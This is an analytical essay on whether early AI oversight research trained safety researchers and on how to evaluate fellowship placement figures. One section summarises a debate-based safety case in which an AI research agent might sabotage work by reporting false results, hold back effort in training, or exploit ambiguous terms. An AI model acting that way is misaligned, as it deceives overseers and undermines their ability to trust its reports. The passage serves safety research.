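METR, like GPQA, measures a task's difficulty by how people perform on it, and the choice of people matters a great deal. Rein told AXRP that METR looks for people who would plausibly do the task in real life, because timing a random person would be uninformative. METR counts only successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task length is two hours, instead of the arithmetic mean of two and a half.

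The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation may take about equally long for people who can do them, even though far fewer people can do the second. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out of the measurement as far as possible. Benchmarks such as GPQA already test whether models can do what few people can, and models had become very good at that while still failing at ordinary tasks with many steps. Timing people who already have the expertise might get closer to measuring whether a model can complete a long task.

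Rein led both GPQA and the later work at METR, and both used human performance as a yardstick. Rein discussed the limits of GPQA when explaining the later work, which is the best evidence in any of these cases that skills transferred from an oversight project. Still, Rein was comparing two benchmarks and did not credit GPQA with teaching METR how to time people.

METR had already compared AI agents with human experts in RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks it released in late 2024. Rein is not an author of RE-Bench, but Barnes and Saunders are. Both had worked on oversight at OpenAI, so other oversight projects may have influenced this approach. Still, testing questions on people before giving them to machines was already normal in language research, where QuALITY comes from, and measuring a question's difficulty by who can answer it is a basic part of psychological testing.

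The baselines also have weaknesses that better training alone may not fix. The January 2026 update, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), covers 228 tasks, 73 of them added from HCAST. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. METR (2026) explained in March that its model can use such estimates, but they mean that the part of the scale that matters most for the latest models depends on informed guesses. According to the forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR also plays down its figures on how reliably people complete tasks, because the participants had too little incentive to finish the long ones.

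The New York team had met a milder form of this. Their judges often stopped a debate too early, and Michael and colleagues suspected that reading another round took effort their scoring rule didn't account for. So Rein had seen people cut a task short when finishing it brought them little. Knowing about the problem evidently didn't prevent it at METR, although understanding experts' incentives doesn't make it less expensive to pay them to complete several days' worth of difficult programming.

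Two statisticians at Berkeley have since improved on the calculation without any apparent background in oversight, so a statistics degree does supply the skill for at least this part of evaluation design. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time increases. They used item-response theory, a standard method for estimating the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from test results. They found that between about two and 30 minutes, extra human time hardly makes a task harder for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their predictions also scored better than METR's on held-out data.

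### Rules that a liar cannot exploit

Designing an oversight protocol means asking how someone who only wants to win would exploit each rule. The New York team had both debaters write their opening statements at the same time, partly because a liar who goes second can build a story around what the honest debater has already said. The team also set no fixed limit on the number of rounds, because debaters could then have lied in the last one without fear of a reply. Psychology courses teach some of this as experimental control, but psychologists usually worry about participants misunderstanding the rules rather than exploiting them.

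The best-documented later use of this skill begins with a rule in the 2018 debate proposal. A full argument about a hard question branches into too many sub-arguments for any judge to read, so the debaters follow a single branch. At each step they choose the point on which they think the other side is weakest, and the judge decides only the small question at the end. This works if an honest debater can always find the false step in a dishonest argument.

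Barnes and Christiano's debates at OpenAI revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments, which break that condition. Under the original kind of rule, a debater who can't point to the flaw in an argument doesn't win, so obfuscation helps the opponent.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on newer debate rules intended to stop an AI system from winning by hiding a false claim among many others. In "prover-estimator debate", an AI system called the prover breaks its answer into smaller claims. A second system, the estimator, gives each claim a probability and doesn't have to name the false one. If the estimator is sure that exactly one of ten claims is false but can't tell which, it can give each of them 90%. But the new rules also require that the conclusion not change when those probabilities shift slightly. If it would change, the protocol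 returns no answer, which is safe but not very useful if it happens often.

The paper by Buhl and colleagues, written at UK AISI, puts this protocol inside a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. The imagined setting is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent by debate and then has to defend four claims:

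1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game gives correct answers nearly all the time.
3. Its error rate stays low once it is at work, because debate-based training continues.
4. The few remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

For each claim, Buhl and colleagues look for ways the agent could get round it. The agent might avoid trying certain winning arguments during training, so that training never reinforces them. It might also use one term in two senses in different branches of an argument, which a judge who sees only one branch wouldn't notice. For the fourth claim, they assume the worst about every remaining error and ask how many harmful actions successful sabotage would take. As an invented example, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, one action in 1,000 is wrong, and sabotage takes ten wrong actions. If errors occur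 independently, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. If they cluster, the chance could be as high as one in ten at the same error rate. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose wiping the agent's computing environment after every run, so that at least it can't accumulate errors across runs.

Buhl and colleagues say that their whole argument "is not strong with current techniques". Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model isn't holding back in training. They also expect that getting reliable judgements from people will be among the hardest parts, and suggest trial debates to find out how people go wrong and by how much. Irving and Askell asked for almost the same experiments in 2019. People who can run them are therefore still needed, although the projects that were supposed to meet that need have ended.

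Other critics doubt that debate researchers have the right background for safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that safety cases for AI alignment mostly try to justify a system after its developers have built it, whereas engineers in established industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. This objection applies only partly to Buhl and colleagues, who plan for training to continue during use. But a safety engineer would still bring skills to this work that running debates doesn't teach.

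Written links to the earlier projects are much stronger here than for METR's trial. Buhl and colleagues cite the 2018 proposal, the OpenAI debates, the New York study and its successor on self-play, and they thank Barnes for comments. But the citations mostly show that a finding spread. Barnes published the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, and a good theorist could have read about it and started working on it without ever meeting anyone from the project. The theory in the sketch draws on computational complexity and game theory, so a degree in theoretical computer science would be better preparation than one in psychology or statistics. Irving is a co-author, but he isn't a trainee, since he was one of debate's inventors. Pfau, who was also at New York University, is a more plausible case, but the paper doesn't describe what he learned there.

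This is also hard to count as a talent effect because the sketch is itself oversight research. If debate never works, skill at designing debates will have been useful mainly within debate research. The fourth claim is the part most likely to be useful elsewhere. In it, Buhl and colleagues stop relying on the agent's honesty and work out how much harm it could do within its error rate. They note that this resembles AI control, Stickland's field at the same institute. But Stickland's oversight project was GPQA, which involved writing and checking questions, not designing rules for a debate.

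## What do training programmes' placement figures show?

Ten careers are too few to show how often oversight work leads to a job in AI safety. Training programmes have figures for hundreds of people, and newcomers now do a good deal of oversight research in these programmes. When Anthropic launched its fellowship, its examples of oversight research included *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which came out of an earlier collaboration between the company's mentors and outside researchers.

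The placement rates that programmes publish run from 25% to 90%. Much of that spread comes from what they count and whom they admit.

### How a fellowship works

A fellowship pays someone to do research for a few months under an experienced mentor. The main MATS programme lasts 12 weeks, in Berkeley, London or online. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, as well as housing, meals and a research manager. About three-quarters of fellows stay for a funded extension of six to 12 months. Anthropic's fellowship now lasts four months. Fellows choose among projects pitched by mentors and aim to produce a public result such as a paper. Anthropic listed Samuel Bowman, who led the New York oversight group, among the potential mentors for its 2026 cohorts.

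Getting in is hard. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers. An unsigned analysis of MATS admissions and alumni data describes how the selection worked. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short, and language models then scored the rest against written criteria. On the empirical track the formula was

score = 0.50*R* + 0.35*T* + 0.15*S*

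where *R* is research skill, *T* is technical ability and *S* is soft skills. Applicants whose experience closely matched the projects they wanted kept all of *R*. Those from an adjacent area kept 85% of it, and those from a distant one 60%. If two people both had an *R* of 80, this rule alone could put them 16 points apart. About 600 high scorers could then apply to individual mentors, who ranked them.

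MATS admits people who are already good at something close to the research they will do there, so its placement rate would probably be high even if the programme taught them very little.

### MATS

The best-documented figures come from MATS's 2024 survey of alumni from its first four programmes. Seventy-two alumni (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person was working on AI capabilities.

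MATS adds the first two figures and reports 78%, but they describe different situations. The 49% includes interns as well as permanent staff. People may do independent research by choice or while looking for a job. One respondent had been applying for safety positions for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful. Just over half of the respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. If those who gave no details did equally well, roughly a third of all respondents had accepted an offer.

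A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, of whom about 85 did not answer. The true share with a job or internship in alignment or control was 22% if none of those 85 had one, and 76% if all of them did. Both extremes are implausible, but the survey data don't determine where between them the true share falls. It is probably below 49%, because people whose careers are going well have more reason to answer a survey from the programme that helped them.

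One group of fellows illustrates how large this bias could be. MATS reported that 61% of the 36 people in its spring 2024 extension were working full-time on AI safety by that December. A third of the group were independent researchers, 22% were doing doctorates, 6% (two people) were at technical safety organisations, and 17% had not found work. When MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, only four respondents had that extension as their most recent cohort, and all four were at AI safety organisations. Some of the 36 had surely found jobs in the meantime, but we would also expect this result if most of the people without jobs ignored the survey.

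The 2025 survey had 123 respondents in all and, according to its analysis, "strong opt-in bias". The analysis also gives inconsistent figures for the share of each cohort at an AI safety organisation: 83% to 100% in its table, but 50% to 80% or a little more in the text below. The survey deserves much less weight than the 2024 one.

In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni "now work directly in AI safety/security". It had trained 446 fellows by then. MATS does not explain in the call how it calculated the figure or whether it counted independent researchers. The 2024 share was 78% with independent researchers and 49% without them, so the share has either barely changed or risen sharply. The addition of "security" also makes the category broader than it was.

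### Six hundred LinkedIn profiles

For *Where do AI safety fellows go?* (winter 2025–26), Christopher Clay avoided the problem of unanswered surveys by going through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including 218 from MATS. About 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety. Clay describes this result as directional, because AI tools extracted the data and Clay then made a quick, subjective judgement about whose work counted as AI safety.

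This method can find only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, which Clay estimates at a third to a half of all alumni. People who left the field are probably harder to find, as with the New York authors, although one reader suggested that senior safety researchers may also leave the fellowship off their profiles to avoid unwanted messages. If no alumni outside the dataset worked in AI safety, the true share of alumni in the field would be between 27% and 40%. Clay's 80% is only limited confirmation of MATS's 80%, because a third of Clay's profiles are from MATS and both methods probably miss people who left the field.

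The dataset is more useful for showing how much the programmes overlap. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, so double counting, as in Stickland's case, would be common. The overlap also affects what a placement means, because someone in a second fellowship is working on AI safety but no employer has hired them yet. A fifth of the people from ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% of those from MATS.

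### When the employer runs the fellowship

Anthropic knows whom it hired without a survey, so its figures avoid most of these problems. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. According to Anthropic's page for its next cohorts, over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. The share who went into safety work is at least this high, because the figure leaves out fellows who did such work elsewhere. The company says only that it has helped "many more" to do safety work at other organisations.

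Its job postings use a different measure, the share of fellows who received a full-time offer. The posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts put this at over 40% for previous cohorts. In another posting in May, Anthropic (2026) gave a range of 25–50%, presumably because cohorts differed. The figures don't contradict each other, since an average above 40% could fall within that range and an offer doesn't always lead to a hire. Still, the later, more detailed figures are less favourable, and the same is true for publications. Anthropic first wrote that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers, then that this was true of one earlier cohort, and now that over 65% of all fellows have published work. Some of the fall may be because recent fellows have had less time to publish. But Anthropic planned its first cohort for 10 to 15 people, and results from such a small, carefully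 chosen group may not carry over to 200.

The Anthropic fellowship is also partly a long job interview. According to the posting, strong performance may indicate that a fellow would suit a full-time role. The hiring rate may therefore reflect screening as much as training.

### Counting people who never answered

AI Safety Camp puts people interested in AI safety into project teams with a mentor for several weeks. It is much cheaper than MATS. Its organisers paid Arb Research for an outside evaluation, *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, though Arb disclosed that two of its directors had attended the camp.

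Of the 24 people who answered Arb's survey, 71% worked on AI safety or had a side project in it. To avoid relying on people who chose to answer, Arb also looked up the careers of 101 participants in three online camps. Of these, 48% had published on AI or AI safety, but only 21 people had first done so after the camp, not counting the camp project and work that followed from it. Eight of the 21, or 7.9% of all 101 participants, had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field and had plausibly changed direction.

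Employment and publications are different measures, so the drop from 71% to 48% is not purely a correction for survey bias. The drop from 48% to 7.9% matters more for the talent defence. Arb studied the same 101 people throughout, and most of the people an ordinary placement rate would count as successes had begun moving into the field before the camp.

Arb Research then estimated what each new researcher cost:

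cost per new researcher = cost of a camp ÷ (participants × share who became researchers because of it)

A camp for about 100 people cost between $60,000 and $300,000, and Arb put the share at 5% to 10%. The cheapest combination gives $6,000 per researcher and the most expensive gives $60,000. Arb's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 comes from the two combinations in the middle. Arb estimated that a grant for someone to spend a year learning AI safety research cost $53,000, so the camp looks like better value unless the $60,000 estimate is right. This tenfold range understates the uncertainty, because eight people out of 101 is compatible with a true share from about 4% to 15%. The calculation also leaves out the value of the participants' time.

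BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, did a similar analysis of its 2022 alignment course. *2022 AI alignment course impact* uses applications to estimate that 18 of the 342 participants (5%) were already working on AI safety when BlueDot accepted them, so the course shouldn't be credited with bringing those 18 into the field. BlueDot then searched online for signs of what each participant was doing later. The course cost roughly £440 per student, which can't be compared with Arb's cost per new researcher.

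### Asking people who had already arrived

In 2023 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, surveyed people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to do so, including staff at AI companies. It asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without a list to choose from. Of 329 respondents, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20% named the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and 12% named effective altruism conferences. Only six people, or 2%, named MATS, which had been running for less than two years.

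This survey can't produce a placement rate because it left out everyone who joined a university group and then went into an unrelated career. The five famous names from early oversight research have the same limitation. Coefficient Giving also has a stake in the answer, since the team whose grantees did well in the survey gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

The survey is more informative about which influences people remember. Respondents named introductions to the field far more often than research training. One explanation is that research training usually comes after someone has decided to work on AI safety. If so, oversight projects probably did more to train people than to recruit them. But a question about career influences also favours what first interested someone over what later made them good at the work. No oversight project appears on the published list of common answers,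 which includes some that only five people gave. This isn't strong evidence against such projects, because few of the 329 respondents can have worked on one.

### The audit of 17 programmes

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) reviews what 17 programmes, including MATS, the Anthropic fellowship, AI Safety Camp, BlueDot and ERA, had published about their results. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes, used AI to find the figures and then checked each one against the live page.

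| What the programme had published | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, including rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method next to the headline figure | 2 |

The most serious gap is the lack of comparison groups. If 80% of fellows work in AI safety, that would suggest a much larger effect if the figure for similar people without a fellowship were 20% rather than 75%. No programme had published anything that would help estimate that figure. Thomas-Walters proposes following applicants who narrowly missed a place.

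Thomas-Walters also found that some of the highest figures came from the least informative documents. LASR Labs, which runs a research programme for 12 to 16 people at a time, reports only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship gives its figure of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) only in an appeal for donations. Neither has published an impact report. BlueDot now advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but gives no definition, denominator or method. Its 2022 count included at least two of these.

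| Source | What counts | Share | Out of | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | Job or internship in alignment or control | 49% | 72 respondents | 54% of alumni |
| MATS, 2024 survey | The same, plus independent research | 78% | 72 respondents | 54% of alumni |
| MATS, call for summer 2026 | Direct work in AI safety or security | About 80% | Not given; 446 fellows in total | Not given |
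| *Where do AI safety fellows go?* | Still in AI safety | About 80% | Alumni among 647 profiles | Half to two-thirds of alumni |
| Anthropic, current page | Joined Anthropic to work on safety | Over 35% | Past cohorts; over 200 fellows in total | Those who joined other employers |
| BlueDot, current claim | "Impactful roles" | 25% | Not given | Not given |

The programmes in this table differ in how selective they are, so their placement figures are not a ranking. BlueDot made offers to 342 of the 450 people who applied to its 2022 course, while MATS recently took about one applicant in 18. A course that admits most of the beginners who apply will place a smaller share of them than a fellowship that picks experienced researchers, even if the beginners learn more.

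Thomas-Walters thought that the programmes with the most money tended to disclose the least, and that AI Safety Camp was the main exception to poor disclosure. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied that the camp had commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to commission one. He added that MATS has the most money of these programmes and tries to share a lot of data. He also said that Coefficient Giving had examined MATS's impact in detail several times but had not published the results. Those results may well justify the funder's confidence, but nobody else can check them.

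Kidd at first doubted that an independent analysis would necessarily be better than the funder's own, because few outside evaluators have the expertise to judge safety work. When readers objected, Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable but thought one would be hard to hire. This concern is fair for judging the quality of research, but it applies less to finding out where people work, which Clay did without special knowledge of research strategy.

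A stronger part of the reply is Kidd's statement that MATS's main goal is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, including those who would have got there eventually. A placement rate doesn't measure speed. To show whether it speeds people up, MATS would need to publish how long its fellows and similar people outside the programme took to find their first safety job.

ML4Good, which runs eight-day residential bootcamps and was not among the 17, replied that the audit had prompted it to publish an impact assessment it had previously used only to apply for funding. ML4Good listed a response rate, an estimate for people who had not responded, a full cost per outcome and caveats about its method. It had chosen its outcome measures before surveying its alumni, though not before running the bootcamps. It had no comparison group but aimed to add one for its next cohort. Other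 programmes may have similar unpublished documents, so they may know more about their outcomes than the audit's low counts suggest.

### No separate figure for oversight

None of these programmes reports outcomes separately for people who worked on oversight. Anthropic names scalable oversight as one of six research areas but gives one hiring figure for all of them. The past projects it describes at length come from security, interpretability and "model organisms", which are AI models that researchers deliberately give bad behaviour to study it. MATS breaks down its 2025 survey by cohort, and its admissions tracks, such as empirical research, theory and technical governance, don't correspond to oversight. Clay's dataset separates people by fellowship, and several of the nine fellowships train people for policy work. Arb treated all the camp's projects together.

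These figures therefore don't give a separate placement rate for oversight fellows, and applying the general rate to them would be a guess. Their rate may be higher than average because their mentors work at the companies that hire, or lower because those companies currently have more vacancies in interpretability or security.

The programmes could easily compare hiring rates by research area, since they know what each fellow worked on, but the groups would be small. If Anthropic's fellows were spread evenly over its six areas, about 33 of them would have worked on oversight, and a hiring rate of 35% in a group that size is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to just over 50%. Several programmes would have to pool their records to detect anything but a very large difference. Comparing oversight fellows with interpretability fellows in the same programme would still be useful,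 because they have passed the same kind of selection and receive the same money and support. This would remove some of the differences that make the programmes hard to compare with one another. Others would remain, because fellows help to choose their own projects, and those who pick oversight may have had different careers in mind from the start.

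## Would these researchers have joined safety teams anyway?

People who choose to spend months on an oversight project are often already interested in AI safety. If one of them later joins a safety team, that interest may be the reason, and the project may have made no difference. A programme's placement rate therefore combines the effect of its teaching with a selection effect, which is a difference in outcomes that comes from whom the programme admits.

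Of the alumni who answered MATS's 2024 survey, 30% said they would have joined the program without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. This is good evidence that fellows were motivated, but weak evidence of what they would otherwise have done. People that motivated had probably looked for other ways into the field and might well have found one. But someone with no other way in also has a good reason to work for free, and the fellowship matters most to that person. It is also easy to say you would work for free when the question is hypothetical.

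Admissions are better evidence. MATS favours applicants whose research experience is close to the project they want. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the summer 2026 application also asked which AI safety courses, programmes and organisations people had been involved with, and for how long. It included a score from 0 to 100 for how closely an applicant's ranking of AI risks matched a reference ordering. Whatever weight reviewers gave these answers, a programme that asks for them expects many applicants to have already started towards a career in AI safety. In the smaller New York oversight group, Stickland and Arnesen also arrived with relevant experience.

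Selecting the applicants most likely to succeed makes sense if the aim is to produce good research, but these applicants often need the least help.

### What the fellows think

MATS also asked its alumni what difference the programme had made. Of those who answered, 78% thought their publication would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without it, and 8% thought the programme had made their publication much better. Among alumni who had got past a first job interview, 49% credited MATS with improving their skills and 38% with giving them something employers would recognise on a CV. Only 8% thought it had not helped their applications.

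The 78% is hard to use because it combines two very different answers, "possibly" and "probably". If "possibly" means a 25% chance that the publication would not have happened without the programme, and "probably" means 75%, then the programme caused between 20% and 59% of the publications, depending on how many people chose each word. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum. Even if a paper would never have existed without a particular mentor, its author might have written another one elsewhere.

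A few alumni reported harm. One would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure the change was for the better. Another found the experience slightly negative overall and became less involved in AI safety afterwards. A full account would subtract cases like these, but a placement rate leaves them out.

Researchers can't know what career they would have had without the training, so even their honest answers are guesses. The analysis of the 2025 survey by MATS cautions that such answers are the alumni's subjective view, not a controlled estimate. Data from AI Safety Camp allow a rough check. Four of the 24 people who answered its survey (17%) believed the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, while the publication records of 101 participants suggested that about 8% had plausibly changed direction. The two figures come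 from different groups and measures, so the gap proves little, but it is what one would expect if grateful participants were more likely to respond. If the camp was pivotal for none of those who didn't answer, the survey share falls to four in 249, or 1.6%.

MATS replies that it mainly aims to speed up careers. That benefit could be large even if every fellow would have joined a safety team anyway. If 60 fellows each start their first safety job six months early, they add 30 years of work in total, yet the placement rate two years later may be the same as it would have been without the programme.

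The evidence for such a speed-up is thin, though. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni reported that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% by one to six months. A founder of Timaeus, a research organisation, thought MATS had probably brought the organisation's research agenda forward by more than a year. These are people's guesses about what would have happened without MATS, and they concern publications and a research agenda rather than first jobs. The dates of alumni's first safety jobs would be much better evidence, and anyone could collect many of them from public profiles.

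### Forty-eight placements, four and a half extra people

The number of people a programme adds to the field is

additional people = *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × (1 − *d*)

where *N* is the number of people trained, *p*₁ is their placement rate, *p*₀ is the rate the same people would have had without the training, and *d* is displacement, the share of the extra placements that went to someone whose post an equally good person would have filled.

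A hypothetical programme trains 60 people and places 80% of them, so it can report 48 placements. If 65% of the 60 would have entered the field anyway, 39 of those placements would have happened without the programme, and it caused nine. If someone equally good would otherwise have filled half of those nine posts, the field has gained 4.5 people.

The programme could report the same 48 placements in every row of this table:

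| Share who would have entered anyway | Placements caused | Additional people, with half displaced |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | 18 |
| 50% | 18 | 9 |
| 65% | 9 | 4.5 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.5 |

Costs change just as much. At MATS's $27,000 per fellow for stipend and computing, excluding housing and staff, the invented programme spends about $34,000 per placement but $360,000 per person who would not otherwise have joined a safety team. The higher figure may still be worth paying if the work is important enough.

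The formula treats everyone who enters the field as equally valuable. It also counts only whether people enter, so it ignores how soon they do. A more practical problem is that a programme can observe only *N* and *p*₁. Employers may know something about *d*. Estimating *p*₀ requires finding people similar to the fellows who did not become fellows themselves.

### The applicant who just missed

Rejected applicants are the obvious place to look, but most of them are a poor match. An applicant near the bottom of 2,200 differs from a fellow in many ways besides the fellowship. Those who only just missed a place are much more like those who only just got one. A near-miss comparison uses this as follows:

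1. Take the scores the programme gave its applicants and find the cutoff for admission.
2. Choose a narrow band on each side of it, for example the last 30 people admitted and the first 30 rejected.
3. Check that the two groups looked alike before the decision, in their degrees, publications and earlier work on AI safety.
4. Fix the outcome before looking at any results, for example full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision.
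5. Have someone who doesn't know who got in look up what everyone is doing.
6. Subtract one group's placement rate from the other's.

The comparison is fair because scores are imprecise. When one senior researcher looked back at early impressions of 60 junior AI safety researchers, the average rating hardly changed, but the changes for individuals had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. If judgements are that noisy, a difference of a few tenths of a point between two applicants is mostly luck.

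A narrow band leaves few people to compare, and a wide one brings back the difference in ability. Regression discontinuity is a way of using more of the data. The researcher plots the outcome against the score, fits one line to the people below the cutoff and another to the people above it, and measures the gap between the lines where they meet the cutoff. In the simplest version,

outcome = *a* + *b*(*s* − *c*) + *τD* + *k*(*s* − *c*)*D*

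where *s* is the applicant's score, *c* is the cutoff, and *D* is 1 for those above it and 0 for those below. The terms in *b* and *k* allow for better applicants doing better, at a different rate on each side if necessary. What remains is *τ*, the sudden jump at the cutoff. If ability rises smoothly with the score and only admission changes suddenly, admission must have caused the jump.

Some people above the cutoff turn down their offers, and some below it get in when others drop out. Researchers deal with this by dividing the jump in outcomes at the cutoff by the jump in participation. Suppose people just above the cutoff are 50 percentage points more likely to take part and 8 percentage points more likely to end up in AI safety. The estimated effect of taking part is then 8 ÷ 0.5 = 16 percentage points, for people whose participation depended on whether they were above the cutoff.

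Many applicants who were narrowly rejected will also have trained elsewhere or got in at the next attempt, since about a fifth of the fellows whose LinkedIn profiles Clay collected had done more than one fellowship. The comparison would then measure the value of this fellowship over the next best option. That is useful to a funder choosing between programmes, but it could make the whole system look useless when each programme is just replaceable by another.

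### Why one cohort is too small

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a simple comparison needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

people in each group. For 80% against 65%, this comes to 7.84 × 0.3875 ÷ 0.0225, or about 135. Slightly different versions of the formula give up to 140.

MATS, one of the larger programmes, has about 120 fellows in a cohort, and only some of them were near the cutoff. If 30 people on each side count as near, a study needs five cohorts. Regression discontinuity needs even more people, because it has to estimate the slopes of the lines as well as the gap between them. A smaller study would probably miss a real effect. With 60 people in each group, the chance of detecting a true 15-point effect is only about 46%, and readers could easily take a null result as proof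 that the programme had failed.

There may be enough data, since MATS's (2026) analysis of how the programme selects its fellows drew on applications from five cohorts. But until summer 2026 each research stream reviewed its own applicants, so scores from different mentors may not be comparable, and there was no single cutoff to study.

The cutoff in the new central review comes too early to be much use for estimating the fellowship's effect. About 600 applicants got past it and could apply to mentors, who had only about 120 places. Suppose being just above the cutoff raised someone's chance of a fellowship by ten percentage points. A fellowship that raises placement by 15 points would then produce a gap of only 1.5 points at the cutoff, and detecting it would take nearly 16,000 people on each side. It would be better to compare the people each mentor chose with the people the same mentor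 ranked next. With around 100 mentors, this could give roughly 100 pairs per cohort, though some runners-up will have gone to another mentor, and a mentor's first and second choices may differ systematically.

A lottery among applicants near the admission cutoff would give cleaner evidence. MATS has objected that its mentors are unpaid volunteers who want to choose whom they work with, and that the most important results take six to 18 months to appear, which it considers a long time given how soon advanced AI may arrive. The first objection is serious, because the programme depends on its mentors. But neither objection rules out looking up what past applicants are doing now, with proper safeguards for their data, because this doesn't affect admissions. None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published this information.

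### Grants, fellowships and start-ups

Other fields have been making these comparisons for years. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent PhD graduates. The funder ranked the applicants and paid those above a strict cutoff, so the study could compare applicants one or two places above it with those one or two places below.

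The grant had a large effect on careers. Of those who narrowly won, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those who narrowly lost. After eight years the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later funding, not counting the original grant, and were more likely to be full professors (28% against 19%). There were no such gaps in mid-career success between other neighbouring ranks, as we would expect if the grant, rather than a difference in ability, was responsible.

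Yet Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the funding line. Narrow winners got the mid-career grant more often partly because more of them applied (59%, compared with 40% of narrow losers). This gap did not arise because losers had left academia or the country. If winners had applied more often but succeeded only as often as the losers who applied, about 15% of them would have won. The rest of the rise to 26% must come from winners succeeding more often when they applied, perhaps because the first grant impressed reviewers or because the money gave winners time to write a better proposal.

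If AI safety fellowships work in the same way, a near-miss study could find a large effect on placement even if nobody had become a better researcher. It could also overstate what the field gains. Some of the Dutch gap may exist because losing discouraged applicants, which would not have happened without the grant scheme. A fellowship that rejects some 2,000 people a year could plausibly discourage many of them, and comparing fellows with rejected applicants would count that harm as a benefit to the fellows.

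The Dutch effect may also be unusually large. When other researchers repeated the comparison across 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America, 20% of narrow winners and 18% of narrow losers won later funding, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Training fellowships for American biomedical researchers are more like oversight projects. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) used every application, successful or not, to one such scheme at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. A fellowship led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. A plain statistical comparison of winners and losers gave a similar estimate to regression discontinuity, so selection seems to have distorted the plain comparison little in this case. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on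 a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) estimated that NIH postdoctoral fellowships raised the chance of winning a later NIH award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. An effect of that size would be very hard to see in AI safety, since detecting a rise from 65% to 72% takes about 700 people in each group.

*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* reports that Russian medical researchers who won a grant did not increase their output more than rejected applicants did. Pooling the Russian data with similar studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark showed a small effect, but the paper attributes it to young scientists who already published a lot and were still improving. Even a before-and-after comparison of people on oversight projects can likewise give the projects too much credit, because someone like Arnesen,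 who arrives with a relevant thesis, is likely to improve quickly wherever they go.

The most instructive example for training programmes is Start-Up Chile, a government scheme that gives new companies about $40,000 and shared office space for six months. A minority also get into its entrepreneurship school, which offers introductions, publicity and monthly meetings with staff, other founders and industry experts. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) examines the money and the schooling separately, which is possible because both stages select by score.

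Companies that got the money and office space did better than rejected applicants. For instance, they were 5.6% more likely to raise capital afterwards. But at the cutoff for selection, there was no statistically significant effect on any outcome. Either the programme was good at picking companies that would have succeeded anyway, or the money did little for companies near the cutoff, and neither possibility would have been visible from an ordinary success rate.

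For the school, the plain comparison erred in the other direction. It suggested that schooling made companies 9% more likely to raise capital, while regression discontinuity put the effect at 21%. The evidence for the 21% figure is fairly weak. Only 59 of the 276 companies that competed for a place got one, and removing a single company raises the probability of so large a result arising by chance from 7% to 11%. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee also disclose that Leatherbee sat on the scheme's advisory board. The school gave companies publicity as well as advice, so the study can't show whether the effect came from what founders learned or from the attention of investors.

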